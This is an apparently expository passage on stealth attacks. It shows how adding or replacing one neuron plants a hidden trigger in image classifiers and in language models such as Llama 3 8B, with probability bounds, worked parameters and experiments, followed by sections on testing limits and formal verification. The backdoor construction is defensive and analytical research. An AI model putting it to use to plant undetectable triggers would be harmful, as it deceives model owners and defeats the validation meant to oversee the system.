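2. Completing the square turns this condition into $\left\|x' - \frac{x_i}{2\gamma}\right\| \le \frac{\|x_i\|}{2\gamma}$. The unsuitable triggers for $x_i$ therefore fill a ball centred at $x_i/(2\gamma)$, and since $x_i$ has length at most 1, the radius of this ball is at most $1/(2\gamma)$.
3. In $n$ dimensions, such a ball has at most $(1/(2\gamma))^n$ times the volume of the unit ball. A random trigger lands in it with at most that probability.
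4. There are at most $M$ of these balls, so the probability of landing in any of them is at most $M(1/(2\gamma))^n$.

The bound is useful only if $\gamma$ exceeds ½, because otherwise a single unsuitable ball could be as large as the unit ball itself.

All the randomness in this argument comes from the attacker's choice of trigger. The bound therefore holds for any validation vectors in the unit ball, however cleverly the owner chooses them, as long as the owner does so without knowing the trigger. To notice the attack with probability $p$, the owner needs at least $p(2\gamma)^n$ validation inputs. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and an even chance of noticing the attack, this is 179 inputs in 10 dimensions, 23 million in 30 dimensions and about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ in 100 dimensions. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the requirement comes close to doubling with each added dimension, which is why Tyukin and colleagues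 refer to validation sets of order $2^n$.

The trigger does not have to be uniformly distributed. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, use the same excluded balls for a random point whose density can be far from uniform. In one example, with 100 dimensions and a threshold factor (equivalent to $\gamma$) of 0.8, the density can be up to 3.1 trillion times the uniform density, and the point still has a 99% chance of being separable from any given set of up to 828,180 others.

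Researchers first used this geometry to repair classifiers. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to fix a system's mistakes without retraining it or damaging what it already does well. The corrector uses a linear rule to separate situations where the system goes wrong from those where it works, then applies a different decision where it goes wrong. The paper reports that in earlier work on detecting pedestrians in video, this removed spurious errors with almost no loss of the network's other abilities. In a stealth attack, the "mistake" is a correct or harmless answer that the attacker wants to replace.

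### A worked example

Take a feature space with $n = 30$ dimensions and a validation set whose feature vectors lie in the unit ball. The trigger's feature vector $x'$ has length 1 and points in a random direction. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a shift of 50, the added unit is

$$A(x) = \max\{1000\,\langle x, x'\rangle - 950,\ 0\}.$$

The modified neuron outputs zero unless the input's inner product with the trigger $x'$ exceeds 0.95. At an inner product of 0.96, it adds 10 to the score of the attacker's chosen label, and at the trigger itself it adds 50. Within the unit ball, every point where the neuron fires is less than 0.32 from $x'$, and these points make up less than one part in $10^{16}$ of the ball's volume.

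If the owner has $M = 10{,}000$ validation inputs, the theorem gives a success probability of at least

$$1 - 10{,}000 \times \left(\frac{1}{1.8}\right)^{30} \approx 0.9998.$$

The theorem assumes a trigger drawn from the whole ball, but this one lies on the ball's surface. The bound still holds because a longer trigger in the same direction is easier to separate from the validation data.

A sigmoid unit could do nearly the same. It would need $\kappa \approx 216$ to add 50 at the trigger while changing each validation score by at most 0.001.

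The example's large weights are a weakness for the attacker. Lowering $\gamma$ would shrink them but raise the risk of discovery, though in high dimensions the added risk is small. With 200 dimensions and $\gamma = 0.6$, the weights would be a quarter as large, and the risk from 10,000 validation inputs would still be below two in a trillion. Even with smaller weights, a stealth attack is hidden only from tests on the validation set, whereas cryptographic methods can hide a backdoor from someone who reads every weight.

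The other weak point is the assumption that the owner's tests stay inside the ball, because the half-space where the unit fires extends to infinity. If the owner could feed the decision map random vectors of length 10, about 30% of them would activate the unit. An attacker who expected this could replace the ReLU with a bell-shaped function, which responds only in a slab around the trigger, so far fewer of these vectors would activate the unit. Tyukin and colleagues note that their theorem extends to such functions.

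### From a feature vector to a real input

The attacker cannot give a deployed classifier a feature vector directly, so they need an input, such as an image, whose features are close enough to the chosen trigger vector. The 2021 theorems use two further numbers, $\delta$ and $\alpha$. The number $\delta$ is the length of the trigger vector as a fraction of the radius of the ball that contains the validation data. The number $\alpha$ is the error in reaching the trigger vector, as a fraction of that vector's length, so $\alpha = 0$ means that the attacker found an input with exactly the intended features.

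For $\alpha = 0$, the attack succeeds with probability at least

$$1 - M\,\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n+1)/2)}\,\frac{\left(1 - (\gamma\delta)^2\right)^{(n-1)/2}}{\gamma\delta},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This formula comes from measuring directions instead of volumes. A validation vector of length 1 can spoil an attack with $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ only if the angle between it and the trigger is less than about 26 degrees. In two dimensions, 14% of all directions are that close to a given one. In three dimensions the share is 5%, and in 30 dimensions it is about three in a trillion. For the worked example, the risk of failure therefore drops from the earlier bound of about 2 in 10,000 to less than 3 in 100 million.

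The earlier theorem gave a weaker bound because a trigger drawn from the whole ball may land near the centre, where any half-space containing it also contains much of the ball. Even with $\gamma$ close to 1, that bound could not exceed $1 - M2^{-n}$. The new bound can be made arbitrarily close to 1 in any fixed dimension if the trigger is exact, $\delta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, but the unit's weights must grow as the bound approaches 1. A trigger outside the ball always works, given a suitable threshold.

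The attacker can also measure everything from the feature vector of a chosen target image instead of from the centre of the space. The same bounds hold with the ball centred on the target, and the trigger can resemble an ordinary picture. Here $\delta$ is the trigger's distance from the target as a fraction of the ball's radius, so keeping the trigger close to the target makes $\delta$ small, which weakens the guarantee.

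The attacker also does not need to know $M$, the size of the validation set, because the unit's weights do not depend on it. $M$ only affects the odds of success. *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the 2021 paper, therefore no longer assumes that the attacker knows $M$. The attacker still needs a radius large enough to contain the validation features.

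An inexact trigger still activates the unit, because the attacker builds the unit around the input's actual features. But the direction of those features is no longer uniformly random, and the guarantee that they avoid the validation data depends on that randomness. The guarantee weakens quickly as $\alpha$ grows, unless the validation data are spread out.

Tyukin and colleagues proved a separate theorem for spread-out data, where the validation inputs are random and small balls in the feature space contain little of the probability. Most validation vectors then extend only a short way from the centre of the data in any one direction, including the trigger's, so enlarging the validation set adds much less to the risk of detection. The table compares the guaranteed probability of success for 2,500 validation inputs in 200 dimensions, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 1/3$ and a constant of 100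 limiting how densely the data may cluster.

| Trigger error $\alpha$ | Any validation set in the ball | Spread-out validation data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | no guarantee | 14.8% |
| 0.15 | no guarantee | 53.3% |
| 0.10 | no guarantee | 88.6% |
| 0.05 | 10.5% | 99.0% |
| 0.01 | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Under the same assumption, the trigger needs to differ from its target in only a few directions. If the attacker varies five of the 200 directions, the guarantee is still 33% for an error of 0.3 and 67% for an error of 0.01. As long as the data as a whole are high-dimensional, a defender therefore cannot rely on limiting how many features a trigger may change.

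### Attacks on image classifiers

Tyukin and colleagues tried the attack on two kinds of small image classifier. In one form of the attack, they added a neuron to the network. In the other, they replaced an existing neuron, which kept the network's size and structure the same. They counted an attack as successful only if the new neuron's output was exactly zero for every validation image.

The first network labelled CIFAR-10 photographs with an accuracy of 87.56%, well below the best networks for that collection. Its validation set contained 1,000 images that the attack did not use. When the attack added a neuron, it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. In the other seven, at least one validation image activated the neuron, though this may not have changed the image's label. With only 20 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 85%.

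Low intrinsic dimension probably made this network harder to attack. Its feature vectors had 128 coordinates, but on average fewer than nine were non-zero for any one image, so the attack had far fewer directions to work with than the size of the layer suggests. The successful triggers still looked very similar to the photographs they were based on, even though their feature vectors differed markedly.

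The second set of experiments used MNIST digits, with about 2,475 validation images and 200 features. All 20 attacks that added a neuron succeeded, as did 17 of the 20 that replaced one. The triggers looked noticeably different from the original digits. The unmodified network gave 14 of the 20 triggers the same label as the digits they were based on. Most of the triggers were therefore not adversarial examples for the original network, and the added neuron caused their misclassification.

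To measure the effect of dimension, the experimenters restricted the triggers to fewer directions. The distance in the table is $\delta$, the trigger's intended distance from its target divided by the radius that contains the validation data.

| Directions available to the trigger | Distance from the target | Successes with an added neuron | Successes with a replaced neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 to 128 | 1/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
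| 32 to 39 | 1/3 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| 30 to 39 | 2/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Cutting the number of directions by about 70% halved the success rate, even though the triggers became more accurate. Their errors ranged from 0.18 to 0.44 with all directions and were at most 0.12 with fewer directions (second row). Moving the triggers further from their targets restored the original success rate. These results match the bounds, in which the risk of failure shrinks as either $n$ or $\delta$ grows.

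However, the bounds badly underestimate the actual success rate. In the first MNIST attack, with 112 directions and an error of 0.179, each validation image could have up to a 15.6% chance of spoiling the attack under the general theorem. Seven images are enough to remove the guarantee, yet the attack succeeded against more than 2,000. Even an exact trigger would leave a risk of 0.05% per image, which is too high to guarantee anything for a validation set of that size. A validation set larger than the theorem's limit may therefore still miss the attack.

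Replacing a neuron is harder to hide because the network loses whatever the old neuron did. But large networks often contain neurons that can be removed with little effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, 85 of the 128 neurons in the attacked layer could each be removed without changing the network's performance on the validation set. Removing any one of the others changed fewer than 3% of the responses, and usually fewer than 1%.

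They then trained 100 classifiers of digits for each of five layer sizes and removed one neuron that looked dispensable from each network. With 400 neurons in the layer, the removal had no effect on the validation outputs in over 90% of networks. With only 10 neurons, it had no effect in over 60%, but when the outputs did change, the damage tended to be much greater. If the owner tolerates errors on up to 0.3% of validation inputs, every network with 100 or 400 neurons in the layer had a neuron that could be removed. They propose several defences, including pruning such neurons.

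These networks were small. The attack calculations also treated pixels as real numbers, while many image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Tyukin and colleagues did not test whether rounding the trigger image would make the attack less reliable.

### Editing language models

Much of the same group later applied the idea to language models. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) changed a single neuron so that a model gave a chosen response to one chosen prompt. They worked with Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, which use the transformer design common to most language models, and Mamba 1.4b, which does not. These models already rescale their internal vectors to lie on a sphere or a stretched version of one, which makes it easier for one neuron to isolate a small region around the trigger prompt.

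Their theory replaces the number of coordinates by a measure of intrinsic dimension. If $x$ and $y$ are the feature vectors of two random inputs, it is

$$n(\delta) = -1 - \log_2 P\big(\langle x - y,\, y\rangle \ge \delta\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is now a threshold instead of the length of a trigger. The measure is high if two random feature vectors are almost always easy to separate by a plane. For vectors spread uniformly over a $d$-dimensional unit ball, $n(0)$ equals $d$. If the vectors all lay near a line, the measure would stay low however many coordinates they had.

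For any fixed trigger, the probability that a random prompt activates the edited neuron is at most

$$2^{-\frac{1}{2}(1+n)},$$

where $n$ is the intrinsic dimension at a threshold that depends on how selective the neuron is. The factor of ½ has a simple explanation. If a random prompt activates the neuron with probability $p$, then two independent prompts both activate it with probability $p^2$. Both feature vectors must then be close to the trigger's, and hence close to each other. The definition says that this happens with probability at most $2^{-(1+n)}$, and taking the square root gives the bound. At an intrinsic dimension of 30, the chance is at most about 1 in 46,000 per prompt. This is much weaker than the bound for a random trigger in the unit ball, but it holds for a trigger that the attacker did not choose at random.

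A prompt consists of separate words and symbols, so an attacker cannot adjust it by tiny amounts the way they can adjust an image. They can instead add random typing errors or put an unrelated sentence in front of the prompt. Sutton and colleagues proved that the same kind of bound then applies to any fixed test prompt, except that it uses the intrinsic dimension of the possible triggers instead of that of the tests. The attacker chooses how to randomise the trigger, so they can look for a method that makes this dimension high.

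The researchers made 1,000 separate edits from each of two collections of factual prompts. In the middle and later layers of all three models, virtually no other prompt from the collection activated the edited neuron. Edits in early layers were less selective, and the measured intrinsic dimension was lower there. The intrinsic dimension was highest about halfway through the models, where the edits also worked best, but it was typically far below the number of coordinates. Attacks with misspelt prompts were selective too, and other misspellings of the same prompt rarely triggered them.

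The method can also be used legitimately to correct a model's errors, as in the earlier work on classifiers. Sutton and colleagues added a special block of neurons that corrected 1,000 or 4,000 wrong answers at once with very little effect on other prompts. The same intrinsic dimension determines how selective a repair or an attack can be, so a model that is easy to correct in this way is also easy to attack. If the planted response ever appeared in use, the owner might mistake it for the kind of factual error that language models often make.

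## What tests on a finite set of data can establish

If a classifier answers every test input correctly, it probably fails rarely in ordinary use, and the owner can calculate how rarely, even if the test missed a stealth attack. The calculation does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses, or show whether the classifier is robust near the inputs it got right. A 2023 theorem describes data for which the classifier is not robust near nearly half of those inputs.

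### What a perfect score implies

If a classifier fails on a random input with probability $p$, it passes $M$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^M$. An owner who wants 95% confidence can rule out every $p$ for which a perfect score would have had a probability below 5%. This leaves

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/M} \approx \frac{3}{M}.$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.0003, or three failures in 10,000 uses.

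*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula to plan tests of software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. To claim with 95% confidence that the software mistakes fewer than 0.2% of under-age customers for adults, a tester must try it on about 1,500 of them and find no errors. The 0.2% limit applies to the average across the test group, so the rate for a particular age could be higher. If the group has equal numbers of every age from 12 to 17, an overall rate of 0.2% could mean that the software is wrong about 1.2% of 17-year-olds and never wrong about anyone younger.

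No analysis of a perfect score can give a lower limit with 95% confidence. A classifier that fails slightly less often than the limit still has a better than 5% chance of a perfect score, and its results are then identical to those of a flawless classifier. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses this comparison to prove a general version, which applies to any rule for certifying a system as safe. Cruder formulas give higher limits. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) compares the exact binomial limit, which reduces to the formula above when there are no failures, with Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound. For 10,000 perfect tests, the exact limit is 0.0003 and Hoeffding's is 0.012, about 40 times as high. A single failure raises the exact limit to about 0.0005.

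The owner must choose the classifier before testing it and draw the tests from the inputs it will meet in use. Suppose an owner has 100 candidate classifiers, each with a failure rate of 0.0004, and gives each one its own 10,000 tests. The chance that at least one passes every test is 84%. If the owner picks that one and claims its failure rate is below 0.0003, the claim is false.

### Failures nobody has seen yet

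Developers usually test until something goes wrong, repair it and carry on, rather than running a fixed number of tests. For this kind of testing, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next input reveals a new kind of failure. The classic estimate of this probability, published by I. J. Good in 1953, is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. The usual error limits for this estimate assume that the number of tests is fixed in advance, so a developer who recalculates after every test and stops when the result looks good may be stopping only because chance has made the estimate too low.

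The new method treats testing as a series of bets. For each candidate value $u$, an imaginary gambler bets against the claim that the probability of a new kind of failure is still at least $u$. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by $1 - \lambda(1 - u)$ if it reveals a new kind of failure and by $1 + \lambda u$ if it doesn't, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the claim is true, the gambler at best breaks even on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money is at most 5%, so reaching that amount is good evidence that the claim is false. The 5% limit covers the whole series of tests, so the developer can check the result and stop at any time. New kinds of failure are common early on and would ruin a gambler who began with the first test, so the method averages over gamblers who start at different times.

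On records of real coding-agent sessions, Li and colleagues obtained tighter limits than two methods based on Good's estimate, one of which was valid only for a fixed number of tests. Their basic method assumes that the tests are drawn independently from the inputs the system will meet after release. An extension allows the test inputs to differ from those later inputs in a known way. A repair that changed how the system handles other inputs would break the assumption, because the earlier tests would have been run on a different system.

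### When an attacker chooses the input

In the earlier one-neuron example, the feature space has 30 dimensions and the added neuron fires only if an input's inner product with the trigger exceeds 0.95. If the feature vectors are uniform on the unit sphere, a random one makes the neuron fire with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{\,1 - 0.95^2}\!\left(\tfrac{29}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-16},$$

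where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which gives the relative area of a cap on a sphere. The chance that any of 10,000 random tests sets it off is less than two in a trillion. At a million tests per second, an owner would need about 130 years for an even chance.

If the modified classifier passes all 10,000 tests, the owner's conclusion that it fails on fewer than 0.03% of random inputs is almost certainly right, because the neuron adds practically nothing to the failure rate. But the classifier gives the attacker's answer every time someone presents the trigger. The failure rate is an average over a distribution of inputs, so a low rate doesn't rule out a possible input that always fails, and an attacker can choose that input instead of drawing one at random.

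An organised search does not remove this difficulty. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that a model can violate a robustness property even though an attack program labels it safe with probability arbitrarily close to 1. It also shows that, if nothing limits how steeply the model's error can rise, a failure rate can jump from 0 to 1 when every input moves by an arbitrarily small distance.

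Sutton and colleagues define worst-case and average-case stability for a classifier at a single input. The classifier is $\epsilon$-stable there if no change of length up to $\epsilon$ alters its answer. It is $\epsilon$-stable *with confidence* $\upsilon$ if a random change within that distance leaves the answer the same with probability at least $\upsilon$. In their model of two overlapping balls, the classifier is $\epsilon$-stable with confidence close to 1 at typical inputs, but it is not $\epsilon$-stable there.

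### Perfect accuracy without stability

In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) constructed data on which a classifier with a perfect score fails both conditions at nearly half of the inputs its owner has tested. The construction works in two or more dimensions and is easiest to picture in two.

Suppose a square sits inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners touching the circle at about (±0.71, ±0.71). Half of the data points are exactly at these corners and have the label 1. The other half have the label 0 and are on the circle close to the axes, for example at (1, 0). A network that outputs 1 inside the square and on its edges, and 0 everywhere else, labels all of these points correctly. However, if the first coordinate of the data point at the top-right corner increases by a millionth, the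 point leaves the square and the output changes to 0.

A second network uses a larger square, extending 0.85 from the centre in each direction instead of 0.71. It also labels every data point correctly, and no change shorter than 0.14 alters any of those labels.

In $n$ dimensions, the square becomes a cube with $2^n$ corners, and both networks compute a score of the form

$$s(x) = -\kappa \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{|x_i| - w,\ 0\}$$

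and answer 1 if it is not negative. The score needs $2n$ ReLU neurons, two for each coordinate. The half-width $w$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the fragile network and $(1 + \varepsilon/2)/\sqrt{n}$ for the robust one, where $\varepsilon$ describes the gap between the classes. Every input with the label 0 has at least one coordinate of size greater than $(1 + \varepsilon)/\sqrt{n}$. The factor $\kappa$ can be any positive number.

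Part (i) of the theorem counts the fragile network's weak points. Let $M$ be the total number of training and validation inputs. For any $q$ between 0 and ½, with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-2q^2M},$$

the network is unstable on at least $(\tfrac12 - q)M$ of them, rounded down, even though it labels every one correctly. The formula is the same as for counting heads in $M$ tosses of a fair coin, because each input has an even chance of being a corner and the network is unstable at every corner. With $M = 10{,}000$ and $q = 0.02$, the exponent is −8, so at least 4,800 inputs are unstable with a probability of about 0.9997.

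At such an input, a small random change leaves the answer the same only if it moves all $n$ coordinates inwards, which has a probability of $2^{-n}$, or about one in a billion for $n = 30$. Any given random change points inwards at only one of the corners, so it alters the answer at all the others.

By part (ii), the robust network exists for the same data and has the same architecture (number of layers and neurons). Both networks have zero error on the training and validation sets, so a training method that uses only this error to compare networks has no basis for choosing the robust one.

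### Why small weights and wide margins do not help

Keeping the weights small, a common way to make a network less sensitive, fails in this construction. The owner can shrink every weight in the first layer by choosing a $\kappa$ as small as they like, and the answers stay exactly the same because only the sign of the score matters. Limiting the score's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio between a change in the score and the change in the input that causes it, fails for the same reason. A small $\kappa$ makes the score change slowly, but the label still changes as soon as the score drops below zero.

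Making $\kappa$ small also brings the weights of the two networks arbitrarily close, because the networks differ only in their neurons' thresholds, by $\kappa\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{n})$. In the two-dimensional example with $\kappa = 0.001$, the difference is about 0.00014, so an auditor who compared weights to within 0.001 would call the networks identical. However, a smaller $\kappa$ reduces only the absolute difference. Relative to their own size, the thresholds in that example differ by 20% for every value of $\kappa$.

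The fragile network's trouble comes from placing its boundary at the very edge of the clear gap between the classes, directly on the data, and not from any overlap in the data. The raw scores do not distinguish the two networks either. Both are exactly zero at every corner, because each score is flat throughout its cube.

### Certificates for the inputs at hand

If the owner can check, by proof, whether a network is locally robust at every training and validation input, the fragile network fails and the robust one passes. Part (iii) of the theorem concerns what such a set of proofs, or certificates, implies for later inputs. If the label-1 inputs lie on the corners of the larger cube instead, the same robust network becomes as fragile as the first one was.

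A subtler version moves only $k$ of the $2^n$ corners outwards onto the robust network's boundary. A random input lands on a moved corner with probability $k/2^{n+1}$, so all $M$ available inputs pass certification with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{2^{n+1}}\right)^M.$$

With one moved corner, 30 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this is about 99.9995%. The owner then has a valid certificate for every available input, but a later input may have no robustness at all. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the number of inputs the owner would have to certify grows exponentially with $n$.

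An owner needs that number only to exclude even the rarest exception. Certifying an input is a test that can succeed or fail, so the limit of $3/M$ applies to it. If the owner certifies 10,000 fresh random inputs for a fixed network without a failure, then with 95% confidence at most 0.03% of ordinary inputs lack the certified robustness. The theorem is consistent with this. If about 215,000 of the billion corners have moved, through an attack or naturally, one input in 10,000 is fragile, and a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no fragile inputs.

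Real networks with nearly the same accuracy can also differ greatly in how many images a verifier can certify. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on the MNIST digits, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. A verifier then tried to certify each network on 100 images against changes of up to 0.007 per pixel value. Across the ten networks, it succeeded on an average of 54% of the images, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

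An owner who picks the network with the most certificates is relying on its advantage to hold for other images. To test this, Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and compared the networks' results on each. The correlation between halves was at least 0.97 for MNIST, but as low as 0.31 for photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost. The Mars networks differed less from one another, and 50 images per half may have been too few to rank them reliably. The verifier also had only five minutes per image, so an image without a certificate was not necessarily vulnerable to small changes.

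### How far the theorem reaches

The 2023 theorem shows that a network with a perfect score can be fragile. It does not show that training would produce that network, and its data sit on the corners of a cube, unlike real photographs. Its loss also compares only the final labels, 0 or 1, with the correct ones. Ordinary training uses a smoother loss that keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in a correct label. This usually pushes the decision boundary at least a little away from the training data.

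Training can still favour fragile networks. *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses gradient descent, the standard training method, on small ReLU networks and data from idealised clusters. The trained networks are accurate but not robust, although robust networks exist for the same data. Each neuron tends to learn an average of several useful features, and the paper argues that this is a key cause of the weakness. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues more generally that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because robustness concerns inputs outside the data set.

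Adversarial training supplies some of the missing information. Bastounis and colleagues accept that it could remove the instability in part (i), but warn that checking a whole neighbourhood of every input may require too much computation in high dimensions. Their own construction can be tested with much less computation. If an owner added a little random noise to each test input, the fragile network would change its answer on about half of them.

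Noise finds adversarial examples here because the data lie directly on the boundary, without the small gap that usually prevents this. In the half-ball model of Sutton and colleagues, which also has no gap, noise of length up to 1 changes at least 12% of labels even in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. Part (iii) is much harder to detect with noise because the network is robust around nearly every input, so the test can only succeed if the owner draws one of the exceptions.

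The earlier theorem that Higham cites on inaccuracy and instability is a stronger result about training. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, first circulated in 2021, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) show that for certain classification problems, every accurate ReLU network of a fixed architecture is unstable on some of the data. Networks can be both stable and accurate on these problems, but their size has to change with the data. If the theorem applies, adversarial training with a fixed architecture can gain stability only by losing accuracy. In the 2023 construction, by contrast, the robust network has the same architecture as the fragile one.

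The stronger claim needs a great deal of data. To guarantee $m$ unstable inputs, the total number of training and validation inputs must be at least a constant times

$$m^{3/2}\left[(N_1 + 1)\cdots(N_{L-1} + 1)\right]^{3/2},$$

where $N_1, \ldots, N_{L-1}$ are the numbers of neurons in the hidden layers. For three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, a single guaranteed unstable input already requires about a billion inputs, multiplied by that unspecified constant. The 2023 theorem has no such requirement, but it guarantees only that some perfect network is unstable.

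Both theorems describe what can happen for some data. A designer can try to avoid their conclusions by violating an assumption, as Higham suggests for high dimension. The easiest assumption to violate in the 2023 theorem is that the learner uses only errors on the data points themselves.

### Which rare failures matter

Whether a rare weakness matters depends on who might encounter it. The table compares three weaknesses, assuming the classifier handles a billion inputs that arrive at random.

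| Weakness | Chance per random input | Chance that 10,000 random tests include it | Expected number in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure at the 95% limit for 10,000 tests | 0.0003 | 95% | 300,000 |
| One moved corner in 30 dimensions | $4.7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 1 in 215,000 | 0.5 |
| The added neuron in 30 dimensions | $1.7 \times 10^{-16}$ | less than 2 in a trillion | 0.0000002 |

A failure rate of 0.0003 matters even without an attacker, because it means 300,000 mistakes in a billion uses. A classifier with that rate could still pass 10,000 tests without a failure. The owner can reduce this uncertainty with more testing, but would need about three billion tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the classifier makes no more than one mistake per billion uses on average.

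If the feature vectors are uniformly distributed, the added neuron is harmless unless someone knows the trigger, and extra random tests against it are a waste of effort. Real data can activate such a neuron far more often than uniform data would suggest. Some of the CIFAR-10 attacks by Tyukin and colleagues failed because a validation image activated the added neuron. A rare trigger can also become common if it starts to circulate, for example as a pattern that people print and copy.

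The owner needs a verifier, rather than more tests, to rule out failures that only an attacker would find. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) used a verifier to choose among networks that all performed well in training. For each pair of networks, the verifier calculated the largest difference between their outputs for any input in a region. The method then repeatedly discarded the quarter of the networks whose outputs differed most from the others', on the assumption that good networks produce similar outputs while bad networks each make different errors.

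In one experiment, 16 networks learned to balance a pole on a cart moving along a short track. The verifier then compared them over a region with a track about four times as long, and three were selected. In 20,000 simulated trials under the new conditions, five networks did well, including all three selected, and the other 11 had low to mediocre results. Agreement between networks is only a heuristic sign of quality, because networks trained on the same data can share a mistake. The control tasks in these experiments were also small, with at most 30 input numbers, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

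## What a formal proof about inputs and outputs can rule out

A verifier can determine whether a property holds for every input in a region, including inputs that only an attacker would choose. Its proof covers only the region and property the owner specified. In the one-neuron attack, a proof about inputs near a validation input is correct but gives no information about the trigger. A property of the whole feature space would expose the added neuron, but it is harder to formulate and much harder to prove.

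### Writing the question as constraints

Amir and colleagues describe the usual form of the verification problem, in which the owner supplies a network $N$, a *precondition* $P$ that limits the inputs, and a *postcondition* $Q$ on the outputs. $Q$ normally describes the failure, so the verifier looks for an input $x$ that satisfies both $P(x)$ and $Q(N(x))$. If it finds one, it returns "satisfiable" (SAT) with that input as a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, it returns "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT), which means that no input satisfying $P$ can cause the failure.

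For local robustness, $P$ limits how far each coordinate may move from a given input, and $Q$ holds when some other label scores at least as high as the original. With ten labels, $Q$ is nine comparisons joined by "or".

As a small example, take a classifier with two inputs and three neurons:

$$h_1 = \max\{x_1 + x_2,\, 0\}, \qquad h_2 = \max\{x_1 - x_2,\, 0\}, \qquad s = h_1 - h_2 - 0.6.$$

The classifier answers "A" if the score $s$ is positive and "B" otherwise. At the input (1, 0.8), $h_1$ is 1.8 and $h_2$ is 0.2, so the score is 1.0 and the answer is "A". The owner wants to know whether the answer stays "A" when each coordinate moves by up to $r = 0.4$. The precondition is $0.6 \le x_1 \le 1.4$ and $0.4 \le x_2 \le 1.2$, and the postcondition is $s \le 0$.

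### Bounding each neuron

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take, one layer at a time.

1. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 1.0 and 2.6. It is always positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and $h_1$ has the same bounds.
2. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$ and $1.4 - 0.4 = 1.0$. After the ReLU, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1.0.
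3. The score is at least $1.0 - 1.0 - 0.6 = -0.6$ and at most $2.6 - 0 - 0.6 = 2.0$.

The lower bound is negative, so this calculation proves nothing. With $r = 0.2$, the same steps give a lower bound of $1.4 - 0.6 - 0.6 = 0.2$, which proves that the answer stays "A". The method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

The bound for $r = 0.4$ is too loose because it combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$. The smallest $h_1$ requires $x_1 = 0.6$ and the largest $h_2$ requires $x_1 = 1.4$, so no single input produces both. In a deep network, this kind of error grows from layer to layer.

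### Replacing the ReLU by a straight line

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. The ReLU complicates this because its graph bends at zero. The bend doesn't affect $h_1$, because $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative in this region, but it does affect $h_2$, because $x_1 - x_2$ can have either sign. Researchers call a neuron like $h_2$ *unstable*.

The verifier can replace the bent graph by a straight line that lies on or above it throughout the neuron's range. The line from (−0.6, 0) to (1.0, 1.0) gives

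$$h_2 \le 0.625\,(x_1 - x_2) + 0.375.$$

Substituting this into the score gives

$$s \ge 0.375\,x_1 + 1.625\,x_2 - 0.975.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, where it equals −0.1. This improves on −0.6 because the effects of $x_1$ on the two neurons now partly cancel, but it still does not prove the property.

### Splitting into cases

The remaining error comes from the unstable neuron, so the verifier checks its two cases separately. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and the score is $2x_2 - 0.6$, which is at least 0.2. If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and the score is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.6$, which is at least 0.4. The score is positive in both cases, so the answer is "A" throughout the region.

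| Method | Lower bound on the score, $r = 0.2$ | Lower bound, $r = 0.4$ | Proves the property for every $r$ below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.25 |
| Straight line | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.37 |
| Two cases | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The last figure is the true limit. At $r = 0.51$, the region includes the input (1, 0.29), whose score is −0.02, and the verifier would return that input as a counterexample.

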